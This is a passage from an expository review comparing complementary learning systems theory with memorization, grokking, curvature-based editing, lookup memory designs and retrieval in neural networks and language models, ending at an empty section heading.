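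Feldman calculates how much accuracy a learner loses if it doesn't fit examples that are the only one of their kind. The calculation assumes 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of each kind proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17 percent of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only one of their kind. A kind that appears exactly once makes up, on average, about 0.47/50,000 of future cases, so a learner that fits none of these examples could misclassify 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percent, of future cases. Guessing among ten equally common classes would get a tenth of those right, which leaves the loss of roughly 7 percentage points that Feldman reports. This loss is large, since the best possible learner in this example has an error of about 15 percent.

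Feldman also gives each training example a memorization score:

score of example *i* = (chance of getting *i* right after training on everything) − (chance of getting *i* right after training on everything except *i*)

Suppose researchers train 100 networks with the hoatzin picture and 100 without it. If 95 of the first group and 15 of the second label the picture a bird, its score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An ordinary robin might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because networks can learn the answer from the other robins. A frog labelled "truck" might score 0.97 − 0 = 0.97. The hoatzin, a useful rare example, and the frog, a labelling mistake, both score high, as the theory predicts.

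A high score means that the network learned the label from that one picture, not that anyone could recover the picture from the weights. This is much weaker than the kind of memorization that worries authors.

Computing the score exactly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it for ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of the pictures, so each picture was left out of training for about 600 of them. About 32 percent of the pictures scored 0.3 or more. Training without those pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

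One study of CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 categories, found 1,015 pairs in which a single training picture strongly affected the answer to a single test picture. After the researchers removed the training pictures in these pairs, accuracy on the matching test pictures fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop in accuracy. However, the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which is a flaw in the collection.

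Feldman's theory has support, at least for labelling pictures. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the result extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorized rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them.

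Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorization happens. They froze every layer of a trained network except the last, which they retrained thousands of times. Only 38 training pictures had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorization had therefore happened in the layers before the last, which also do the general work of recognizing objects.

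### Sorting the weights by curvature

Memorized and general knowledge might use the weights differently even if they share the same layers. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a difference in how sensitive a model's error is to changes in its weights.

The loss, a model's error on its training data, can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with the weights as the position on the map. Training moves the model down into a valley. Curvature measures how sharply the ground bends upward in a given direction, which is a particular combination of changes to many weights. At the bottom of a valley, a small step of size *d* in a direction with curvature *c* raises the loss by about ½ × *c* × *d*², so the weights can move a long way in a flat direction without raising the loss much.

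Earlier researchers had linked memorization with high curvature. If a model has memorized a passage exactly, a small change to the weights involved can ruin its recall, so the error on that passage curves sharply as those weights change. Merullo and colleagues found that memorization is instead linked with low curvature when the error is averaged over many texts.

An invented example with 1,000 training texts shows why. One direction matters to grammar and has a curvature of 2 for every text, so its average curvature is also 2. Another direction matters only to a single memorized text, with a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. The second direction is 50 times sharper than the grammar direction for the memorized text, but 20 times flatter on average. Each memorized text has its own directions, and averaging over all the texts makes these directions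 look nearly flat.

Calculating every curvature in a large model is impossible in practice, because the full table has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. The researchers instead used a known shortcut. For each block of weights, they recorded which incoming signals tended to vary together, and which of the error signals that training sends back did so. With these records from about 20 million tokens of text, they could split the block into components and rank them from most to least curved. Each component is a pattern that runs through the whole block, so it has no separate location as a brain region does.

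### An edit that removes recitation

Merullo and colleagues' main language model was OLMo-2 7B, which has about seven billion weights. Its developers have published its training data, so researchers can check whether a passage was in it. Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and counted the passage as memorized if the model predicted each of the next 48 tokens correctly. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,000 passages, and they used half to choose the settings of their edit and half to test it.

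They also trained image models on ImageNet after giving 10 percent of the pictures random labels, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. If a model learned one of these random labels, it had clearly memorized it.

The researchers edited the model by keeping the most curved components, up to 60 percent of the total curvature, and setting the rest to zero. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers and did not retrain it.

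The curvature edit cut the share of test passages the model reproduced exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. On a separate set of famous historical quotations, exact completion fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. A rival method, which trained on a list of memorized passages to suppress, did about as well on similar passages but left 60 percent of the quotations intact. The curvature edit needed such a list only to decide which layers to change.

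Some traces of the book survived the editing. Given the first words of the first Harry Potter novel, the original model continues with the text of the book. The edited model puts Privet Drive in London and then returns to the book's sentence.

Editing the image models cut the share of false labels they reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The edited models gave true labels for two thirds of the mislabeled pictures, although training had always paired them with false ones. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. General knowledge of categories such as frogs was already in the weights, but the memorized false labels had been overriding it.

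The effect on other abilities of the language model varied widely:

| Task | Example | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | Finishing a training passage or a famous quotation | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | Two-digit sums, word problems | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | Trivia with no source supplied | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | The same trivia with the relevant Wikipedia page | 93–99% |
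| Logical reasoning | Working out whether a true-or-false expression holds | 95–106% |

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but added it up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether a model of this size has memorized many sums or adds with precise machinery that few other tasks use and that therefore looks flat on average.

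The model also retained common facts better than rare ones. It could still name a country's largest city almost as well as before, but its score on matching companies with their chief executives fell by 78 percent. This fits the idea that a fact found in many texts comes to be stored partly in the shared, more curved components.

### How far the comparison with patients goes

This superficially resembles the case of H.M., who lost a kind of memory and kept his intellect. But losing one ability and keeping another is weak evidence for two systems, because the lost ability may be more fragile. If an edit lowered the chance of getting each token right from nearly 100 to 93 percent, only about 3 percent of 48-token passages would be recited without error (0.93^48). The same drop would hardly affect scores on a multiple-choice logic test.

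Merullo and colleagues also counted near matches, allowing up to a quarter of the tokens to differ, and the edited model still scored only 8.8 percent. Small slips are therefore a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because a model continues from what it has just written and one wrong word can throw off the rest. The image models are better evidence, because a general weakening of the network would not raise its accuracy on new pictures by almost five points. The edit must have removed something tied specifically to the false labels.

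Neuropsychologists are more confident that two abilities depend on different systems when one kind of damage mainly impairs the first and another kind mainly impairs the second, as amnesia and semantic dementia roughly do. The curvature edit provides only half of this evidence. The other half would be an edit that destroys a model's reasoning and general command of language but leaves its recitation intact.

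The table also shows a gradual change, with arithmetic and factual recall falling between recitation and logic. The 60 percent cutoff is a setting the researchers chose after trying values up to 90 percent. The hippocampus and the neocortex also differ by degree, but they are separate tissues with separate wiring. The flat components of a language model are one end of a ranking. They have no wiring of their own, and they learn by the same rule and from the same data as the curved ones.

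Xuanming Zhang (2025) argues in *Generalization or Memorization* that memorization and generalization are distinct modes between which a model switches, rather than ends of a continuum. His main example is grokking in small networks trained on algorithmic puzzles, and it is uncertain whether large language models behave the same way.

### Recitation that borrows from general ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubt that models use a separate mechanism to recite memorized text. Most earlier work had examined passages that a finished model happened to have memorized. Huang and colleagues instead started from a saved point in the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and continued training two copies on the same text. They inserted new passages into one copy's text, each 256 tokens long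 and published after the original data had been collected. Any difference between the copies therefore had to come from those passages.

After seeing a passage once, a model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce only about 12 tokens of it in a row, or about 5 if the researchers had shuffled the words. Versions that had trained for longer, and were therefore better at predicting text in general, memorized more of each passage. It isn't obvious why general skill should help so much if the model stores memorized text separately from its general knowledge.

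The researchers then copied internal signals from the model that had memorized a passage into the one that had never seen it, while both processed the same opening words. Copying the signals at the last layer made the second model produce the next memorized token in 85 percent of cases. But no single copying step made it produce four memorized tokens in a row, so the passage was not stored in any one place.

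Huang and colleagues also tested which model's weights the transplants depended on. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still succeeded when the layer's calculation used the weights of the model that had never seen the passage. That model could predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens on its own. They conclude that a model holds information about some of the tokens and rebuilds the rest from its general ability with language. For example, it can predict a closing bracket from the opening bracket without any memory of the passage.

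This overlap hindered attempts to make a model forget specific passages. The team tested three such methods on a small model. Two, which worked by further training, appeared to suppress most passages, but a slightly different prompt often brought them back. The model still reproduced 22 percent of the passages in full with the original prompts and 56 percent with reworded or shifted prompts. The third method, which switched off chosen neurons, held up better but often left the model repeating itself.

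The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Merullo and colleagues accept that memorized text is probably spread widely through a model, and their components span whole blocks of weights. Their edit also caused the kind of damage that Huang and colleagues predicted. The edited model got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, and its perplexity on ordinary text (roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token) rose from 19.0 to 22.8. When they repeated the test with shifted prompts, the longest match with the original text grew from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They don't claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

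Together, the experiments suggest that recitation depends more than reasoning does on weight patterns that the model uses for few other texts, but that it also needs the general language ability used in reasoning. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and larger ones could be organized differently. Huang and colleagues did their transplants mostly in a model with 160 million weights.

Their work also limits what Feldman's argument can justify. Feldman was concerned with rare cases, but Huang and colleagues point out that the texts language models memorize are usually neither rare nor noisy. A model may need to memorize an unusual fact to answer questions about it, but that doesn't explain why it would need to be able to recite a popular novel.

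### Building the second store in

Since 2025, some developers have built a division between memorized and general knowledge into their models instead of relying on one to develop during training. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and Peking University call their version Engram, after the neuroscientists' term for the physical trace of a memory. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that ordinary models spend a lot of computation on things they could look up in a table. In one published example, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents "Wales" as a country, then as part of a royal title, and takes about six layers to identify the person.

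Engram adds a very large table of numbers. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows. "Princess of Wales" and "Prince of Wales" share the two-token phrase "of Wales" but lead to different rows for the full phrase, which does something like the job of pattern separation. A gate then compares the fetched numbers with the model's current state:

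gate = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *h* is the current state, *k* is a version of the fetched numbers, *d* is the length of each list, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the fetched information by the gate before adding it. If the table's entry doesn't fit the context, the gate moves towards 0 and the entry has little effect.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. Cheng and colleagues trained one such model with 72 of these blocks and another with 55, replacing the other 17 with a table of 5.7 billion numbers. The comparison was unusually fair because both models had 26.7 billion weights in total and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

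The model with the table did better on nearly every test. Its score rose from 57.4 to 60.4 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and from 50.9 to 55.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, which mainly tests reasoning. It gained only 0.2 points on PopQA, which asks about facts. The researchers explain that the table takes over routine recognition and leaves more layers free for other work. In support, they found that the signals in layer 5 of the new model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the old one.

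Smaller models performed best when the table got 20 to 25 percent of the spare capacity, meaning the weights that are inactive for any given token. Performance fell when a larger table left too little capacity for the experts.

Switching the table off in the finished model produced a much sharper contrast than the curvature edit. Scores on factual questions fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their original level, while reading comprehension kept 81 to 93 percent. The model had come to depend on the table for facts and had never trained without it. Cheng and colleagues warn that this mismatch between training and testing adds noise to the results, so the figures don't show how well a model trained without a table could recall facts.

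Released models already use this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram numbers in two modules, which also cover phrases of four tokens. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) compares this Engram store with a similar one in a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *NGM* (2026) lists several other designs of this kind and proposes one that reuses a finished model's existing numbers without further training.

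In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) divided knowledge by subject instead of by phrase. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 broad groups, then split each group into 16, down to four levels, and attached blocks of extra weights to the groups. For a question about chemistry, a small general model, called the anchor, loads only the blocks for the matching groups.

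Each training document changes only the anchor and the document's own blocks. A third-level block changes for about one document in 4,096, and those documents cover similar subjects. Pouransari and colleagues argue that this protects rare facts from catastrophic interference, because unrelated documents no longer overwrite them.

The largest gains were on the rarest facts. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights gave the correct atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements 17 percent of the time. With added blocks that increased its size by about 10 percent, it was correct 83 percent of the time. Compared with an extra block of the same size that was the same for every question, the matching blocks raised the average score on tests of specific knowledge from 51.3 to 54.9 percent. Scores on tests of common knowledge were practically unchanged, at 64.5 percent with the matching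 blocks and 64.4 percent with the control.

Both projects therefore support the engineering side of CLS theory, the idea that a learner can benefit from keeping specifics apart from general structure. Neither store works like a hippocampus, and neither changes in ordinary use. Engram's table used five times the usual learning rate but still built up its entries gradually over billions of tokens. It holds short phrases rather than events, and Apple's blocks hold knowledge about subjects.

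A separate store makes some knowledge easier to find and remove. When the Apple team blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank in a model with 410 million weights, the model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 percent. The team calls the result preliminary but suggests that a developer could use this to delete someone's data or restrict access to it. Atomic numbers belong to one narrow subject, whereas a famous novel also appears in reviews, quotations and fan sites, so its sentences would probably be scattered across many blocks and partly in the anchor.

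## Grokking: when generalization arrives long after memorization

The student network in the teacher-and-notebook model predicted worse when replay went on too long, but some networks improve with prolonged training. They fit their training examples early while doing no better than chance on new ones, then start getting the new ones right after far more training on the same examples. Researchers call this grokking. It seems similar to consolidation, because the network appears to turn stored cases into a rule by repetition.

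### Division on a clock with 97 hours

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported the effect in small networks at OpenAI. Their tasks included arithmetic modulo a prime number, which works like a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 96 + 2 is 1. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because doubling 49 gives 98, which is 1 on this clock.

The researchers gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained a network on half of all possible divisions and tested it on the other half. The task was like filling in the blanks of a multiplication table written in an unknown alphabet.

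The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it still showed very little generalization, and its error on the unseen questions had been growing since about step 100. Its accuracy on those questions came close to perfect only near step one million.

Networks took much longer to generalize when they trained on less data. In a task about rearranging five objects, when the networks trained on roughly 25 to 30 percent of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Removing five points would therefore multiply that time by between five and eight. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen cases tended to rise together. For some operations, the networks did not generalize within the 100,000 steps allowed. With *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, they could memorize as much as 95 percent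 of the table without learning to fill in the rest.

### Inside a network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inner workings of one such network to see what it had learned. The network learned addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30 percent of them, about 3,830. Its weights were adjusted once per epoch, meaning one pass through the training set.

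The training also used weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Training then reduces the sum of two things:

error on the training data + ½ × α × (sum of all squared weights)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that do little to reduce the error shrink towards zero.

The network had found a way to add by rotating. Imagine a wheel with 113 marks around its edge. Turn it by *a* marks and then by *b* marks, and it stops at *a* + *b*, with full turns dropping out as they do on the clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and it combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

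cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets how many marks the wheel moves when a number goes up by one. For each of the 113 possible answers *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

On a single wheel, some wrong answer always scores almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five wheels, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

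Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five waves made the error much larger. Deleting nearly everything except the five lowered the error by 70 percent, so the rest was slightly harmful noise.

Once they knew the rule, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network with two measurements. In the first, they kept only the five waves to see how well the rule worked by itself. In the second, they removed the five waves and measured the error on the training sums to see how well the network could do from memory.

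| Phase | Epochs | Error with the rule alone | Training error without the rule | Error on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the usual scores hardly changed while the network built a general method, or circuit, and gradually relied less on memorization. Performance on unseen sums improved suddenly afterwards, during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Until then, the memorized solution was probably still producing confident wrong answers to unseen sums, which outweighed the general circuit's correct answers.

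### Why the rule arrives late

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to how much weight each solution needs, since weight decay penalizes large weights. Suppose, for example, that memorizing one sum takes one unit of weight and that the rule takes 1,000 units however many sums it covers. With 500 training sums, memorizing takes half as much weight as the rule, but with 3,830 it takes almost four times as much. Training finds the memorized solution first because it is quicker to learn. Weight decay then slowly shifts the network to the rule if the rule needs less weight.

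Researchers tested whether memorizing more examples takes larger weights by training some networks on random answers, which offer no rule to find, and others on so many sums that they relied almost entirely on the rule. To give answers with the same confidence, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, while the networks that used the rule did not.

The theory also predicted an effect that Varma and colleagues believe nobody had reported before. They took a network that had learned the rule from the full table and continued training it on a small part of the table. When that part contained fewer than a critical number of sums, accuracy on the omitted sums fell from 100 percent to almost zero, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. They call this ungrokking. Unlike in the penguin experiment, where new facts damaged old ones, the network received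 no new facts. It lost the rule because the remaining examples were few enough to memorize with small weights.

Near the critical training-set size, the memorizing and generalizing solutions are about equally efficient. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six ended up with only partial accuracy on unseen sums, including one that reached 83 percent.

A weak point of this explanation is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Nanda's networks grokked only with weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suspect that ordinary training has a mild built-in preference for simple solutions, which weight decay strengthens.

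For grokking to occur, the network must also memorize faster than it learns the rule. Song and Ye (2026) measured both speeds in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using modular division and random data of equal size. They estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorizing half of the table for division modulo 113 would take about 55,000 weights. By their fitted formula, a network with twice the necessary capacity needs about 3,100 epochs to memorize random data, while one with ten times the capacity needs about 37.

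Small networks therefore learned the rule first and showed no delay, even when they had room to memorize everything. Only networks large enough to memorize quickly grokked consistently. Larger primes mean more data, which takes longer to memorize, and the formulas predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of network would grok every time. None of the sizes tested at 197 and 199 grokked every time.

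Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without relying on weight decay. A network can often fit its training data while its features, the patterns its units respond to, stay close to their random starting state, which researchers call lazy learning. The network generalizes only later, once its features have adapted to the task.

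They could control the delay with one number that multiplies the network's output. If the multiplier is 1,000, the weights have to move only about a thousandth as far to change an answer, so the network fits the data almost without changing its features. A large multiplier lengthened the delay, and a small one removed grokking altogether, including in the kind of network that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In one of their examples the weights grew during grokking, so shrinking weights cannot explain it.

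This agrees with *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. The two accounts may be compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast lazy phase and then a slow drift to a better solution, with weight decay starting or speeding up the drift. Still, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight size and late generalization unclear.

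### When the jump is in the scoring

Some of the suddenness has a more mundane cause. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) uses a teacher and a student much like those in the notebook model, but without the noise. The student is again a plain weighted sum, so it has no features to learn and no separate circuits.

They counted an answer as correct if its error fell below a fixed cutoff. Late in training, the two errors settle into a simple relation:

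error on new inputs ≈ error on training examples ÷ (1 − √λ)²

Here λ is the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, the error on new inputs is about twice the training error. With 1,000 weights and 1,111 examples, it is about 380 times as large. Both errors fall smoothly, but the training error falls below the cutoff long before the error on new inputs does. Accuracy therefore rises early on the training set and, after a long delay, rises steeply on new inputs, although nothing special happens in the student at that moment.

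Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in ordinary linear regression. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a learner can have the right value for the relevant feature and still miss an accuracy target because it has not fully lost its fit to irrelevant details. This happens near the point where the model can only just fit its data, which is also where the student in the notebook model overfitted most.

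Scoring cannot fully explain the adding network's sudden improvement, because its error on unseen sums, which is measured without a cutoff, also dropped suddenly. The five waves are direct evidence that the network changed its method. But without a look inside the model, an accuracy curve is poor evidence that it has moved from memory to understanding.

### Grokking in language models

The arithmetic networks were trained on each example thousands of times. Language models are usually trained on most of their text about once, so it was unclear whether anything similar happens in them.

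Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights and public training data. They took 10,000 training texts from each of four fields, including mathematics and code, and recorded when the model's error on each text became low and stayed low. They compared these times with the model's scores on tests in the same fields.

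Different groups of texts reached low training error at different times, and scores on related test questions began to rise steadily only later, so there was no single jump. The delay was longer for groups that reached low error late. During the delay, the model increasingly sent similar texts through the same experts. This measure tracked test scores much better than training error did, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. This suggests that the model was reorganizing while its training error stayed flat, as the adding network did.

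The evidence has several weaknesses, however. Li and colleagues call a text memorized when the model's error on it is low, which is a much weaker test than whether the model can recite it. A text can meet their definition before the model has trained on it, if the model already predicts it well from similar material. The correlations come from at most ten versions of one model. The team also had to fine-tune each version before testing it, so the delay may not come from the original training alone, an objection Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*.

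Muckatira and colleagues ran a cleaner test on much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. They separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not.

In five of six areas of grammar, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such a lag. The sixth area had no lag, and the researchers had left out grammar that the models learned very early or never learned, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is. Still, it is the closest of these findings to what CLS theory describes, in which particular phrases are learned before the general construction.

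More training does not always produce delayed generalization. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained models on addition and subtraction of the digits 0 to 9 and held out four problems: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A model with about 1,500 weights solved all four every time. Models with about 5,000, 20,000 and 10.6 million weights learned the other 196 problems but scored 0 percent on the held-out ones. The largest still had not generalized after 1.5 million training steps.

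They conclude that memorization can be a stable end point, not just a stage before a model learns the rule. By the efficiency argument, this is probably because 196 problems are few enough to memorize efficiently. But this is a toy experiment with four test questions, so it is weak evidence about large language models. Even the small model that succeeded got every addition wrong when the numbers went up to 19, so it had not learned to add in general.

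### Sleep and sudden insight in people

People also sometimes discover a rule abruptly after long practice, and sleep may help them. The best-known evidence is an experiment with the number reduction task that Ullrich Wagner and colleagues published in 2004. In each trial, a person applies two simple rules to a row of digits and gives seven responses, the last of which is the answer. *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States* describes a shortcut that participants aren't told about. The last three responses always mirror the three before them, as in 4, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9, so the second response already gives the answer.

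Without sleep, about 20 percent of people find the shortcut. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) reports that a night of sleep between two sessions tripled this figure.

Later results are mixed. *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* repeated the experiment and found insight in four people (18 percent) after a quiet night and in nobody after a day awake. The difference was in the same direction as in the original experiment but was not statistically significant, and the sleepers did no better than people who have not slept usually do.

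In a nap study by Célia Lacaux and colleagues, 83 percent of people who reached only the lightest stage of sleep, N1, found the shortcut, compared with 30 percent of those who stayed awake and 14 percent of those who went on to the deeper stage N2. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a preregistered study, *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task*. They asked 90 people to press one of two buttons according to the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the right button, without any announcement. Among the 68 people with usable data, N2 sleep during a 20-minute nap made people more likely to notice the change, and N1 sleep did not.

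Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Löwe and colleagues also cite other studies that found no benefit from sleep. The safest reading is that sleep sometimes helps people find a hidden regularity, but researchers have not established how much or why.

One proposed reason is the weakening of many brain connections during sleep, which Löwe and colleagues compare with the shrinking of weights in machine learning. In their simulations, shrinking the weights suppressed irrelevant features and produced delayed, abrupt learning, as in grokking. They also found that a feature of the brain's electrical activity predicted insight even after accounting for sleep stage, but that analysis was exploratory, and nobody knows how electrical signals correspond to weakening connections.

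*Memory loss at sleep onset* proposed a human version of cleanup. Volunteers learned where objects belonged on a grid, and a hidden rule fixed every position. The initial hypothesis was that light sleep would help people find the rule and erase their memories of the individual positions, which they would no longer need. This hypothesis is not itself evidence that cleanup happens in people.

### How far the comparison with consolidation holds

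Repetition seems to improve the brain's general knowledge even after performance stops changing. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Do Mice Grok?*, reanalysed recordings from four mice that had learned to tell one mixture of odours from hundreds of others. The mice mastered the task in 8 days and kept practising for another 18. Their behaviour stayed the same during the extra practice, but activity in a smell-processing region of cortex separated the target from the other odours more and more clearly. Mice that practised longer also tended to do better on difficult new odours. However, the experimenters presented those odours only at the end, so it is unclear whether generalization came late and suddenly, as grokking would require.

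The resemblance is weaker for the memorized cases. In CLS theory, the neocortex can extract a rule while the hippocampus keeps the episode. The adding network has one set of weights, in which memory and rule are alternative ways of reducing the same error, and weight decay removes the memory when the rule takes over. People who work out the pattern in their commute can usually still remember a particular bad morning, but a grokked network keeps no record of the sums it trained on and answers them the same way as the rest.

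The adding network also had far more repetition than the people in the sleep studies. By epoch 9,400, when cleanup began, it had processed about 36 million examples, counting each repeat of its 3,830 training sums. The people had at most a few hundred trials and a night's sleep. Replay adds uncounted repetitions, but it also mixes memories from many parts of an animal's life, while the network trained only on the same fixed set of sums.

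Whether further repetition helps or harms depends mainly on the material:

| Material | Effect of continued training |
|---|---|
| Half of an error-free division table | Accuracy on unseen cases rose from chance to nearly 100 percent |
| A small part of the table, after the network had learned the rule | Accuracy on the omitted cases fell to almost zero |
| 196 digit problems and a large model | No generalization after 1.5 million steps |
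| Noisy experiences, in the notebook model | Predictions improved briefly or not at all, then worsened |

Repetition helps a model generalize when a learnable rule exists, the examples are numerous and accurate enough to favour that rule, and the training has some tendency towards simple solutions. With too few examples, repetition can preserve or even restore memorization.

Cleanup also depends on having a rule that gives exactly the same answers as the memorized sums, so the network can discard them without raising its training error. Most writing can't be reproduced by a short rule. If a model stopped storing the second chapter of a novel, it would predict the chapter's wording less well, and its training error on those pages would rise. Grokking is therefore no reason to expect longer training to remove memorized passages from a language model, even one that has also learned a lot of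 grammar from them.

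## The context window and retrieval as a fast memory

Huang and colleagues found that a model with 6.9 billion weights could repeat only about 12 tokens in a row from a passage after training on it once. An ordinary chatbot can copy out the whole passage if a user pastes it into the prompt. Researchers who apply CLS theory to language models therefore usually look for a counterpart to the hippocampus outside the weights, but they disagree about where it is.

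### Candidates for the hippocampus

Most proposals compare a model's weights to the neocortex. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, compare the hippocampus to retrieval, in which software looks up stored text and adds it to the model's input. They compare the software that manages an AI agent's notes and plans to the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead used for planning. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* compares in-context learning to the hippocampus and working memory together. Working memory is the small amount of information a person keeps active for a short time, such as a phone number while dialling. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, compare in-context learning to working memory and the prefrontal cortex, not the hippocampus.

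In a university lab's blog post, *Complementary Learning Systems for Language Models*, Bommireddy (2026) instead assigns skills to the weights and facts to external memory. This division is too simple, because models answer many factual questions from their weights alone.

For retrieval, software splits documents, or notes from earlier conversations, into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that reflects its content. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and pastes them into the context window. If a tenant tells a chatbot that her lease allows cats, the software can save a note and retrieve it when she asks in a later conversation whether she can get a kitten.

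Inside the model, a mechanism called attention does something similar with the text already in the context window. As it processes each token, the model scores how well each earlier token matches what it needs. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token *i* = exp(score of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

If three tokens score 5, 2 and 1, their shares of attention are about 94, 5 and 2 percent, so the model draws almost entirely on the first. In this way, a question about the deposit can retrieve the clause about the deposit. This resembles pattern completion, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* cites work showing that attention is equivalent to a prominent model of how the hippocampus and cortex interact. The equivalence is between two mathematical models, so it applies to the brain only as far as the hippocampal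 model is accurate.

The context window and the retrieval store have several properties that CLS theory requires of a fast memory. They can store a document after one exposure. Reading a lease changes no weights, so it can't damage what the model knows about other leases, which avoids the penguin problem. They also keep the exact wording, whereas in the theory the hippocampus stores reduced descriptions.

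### The same facts in the weights and in the context

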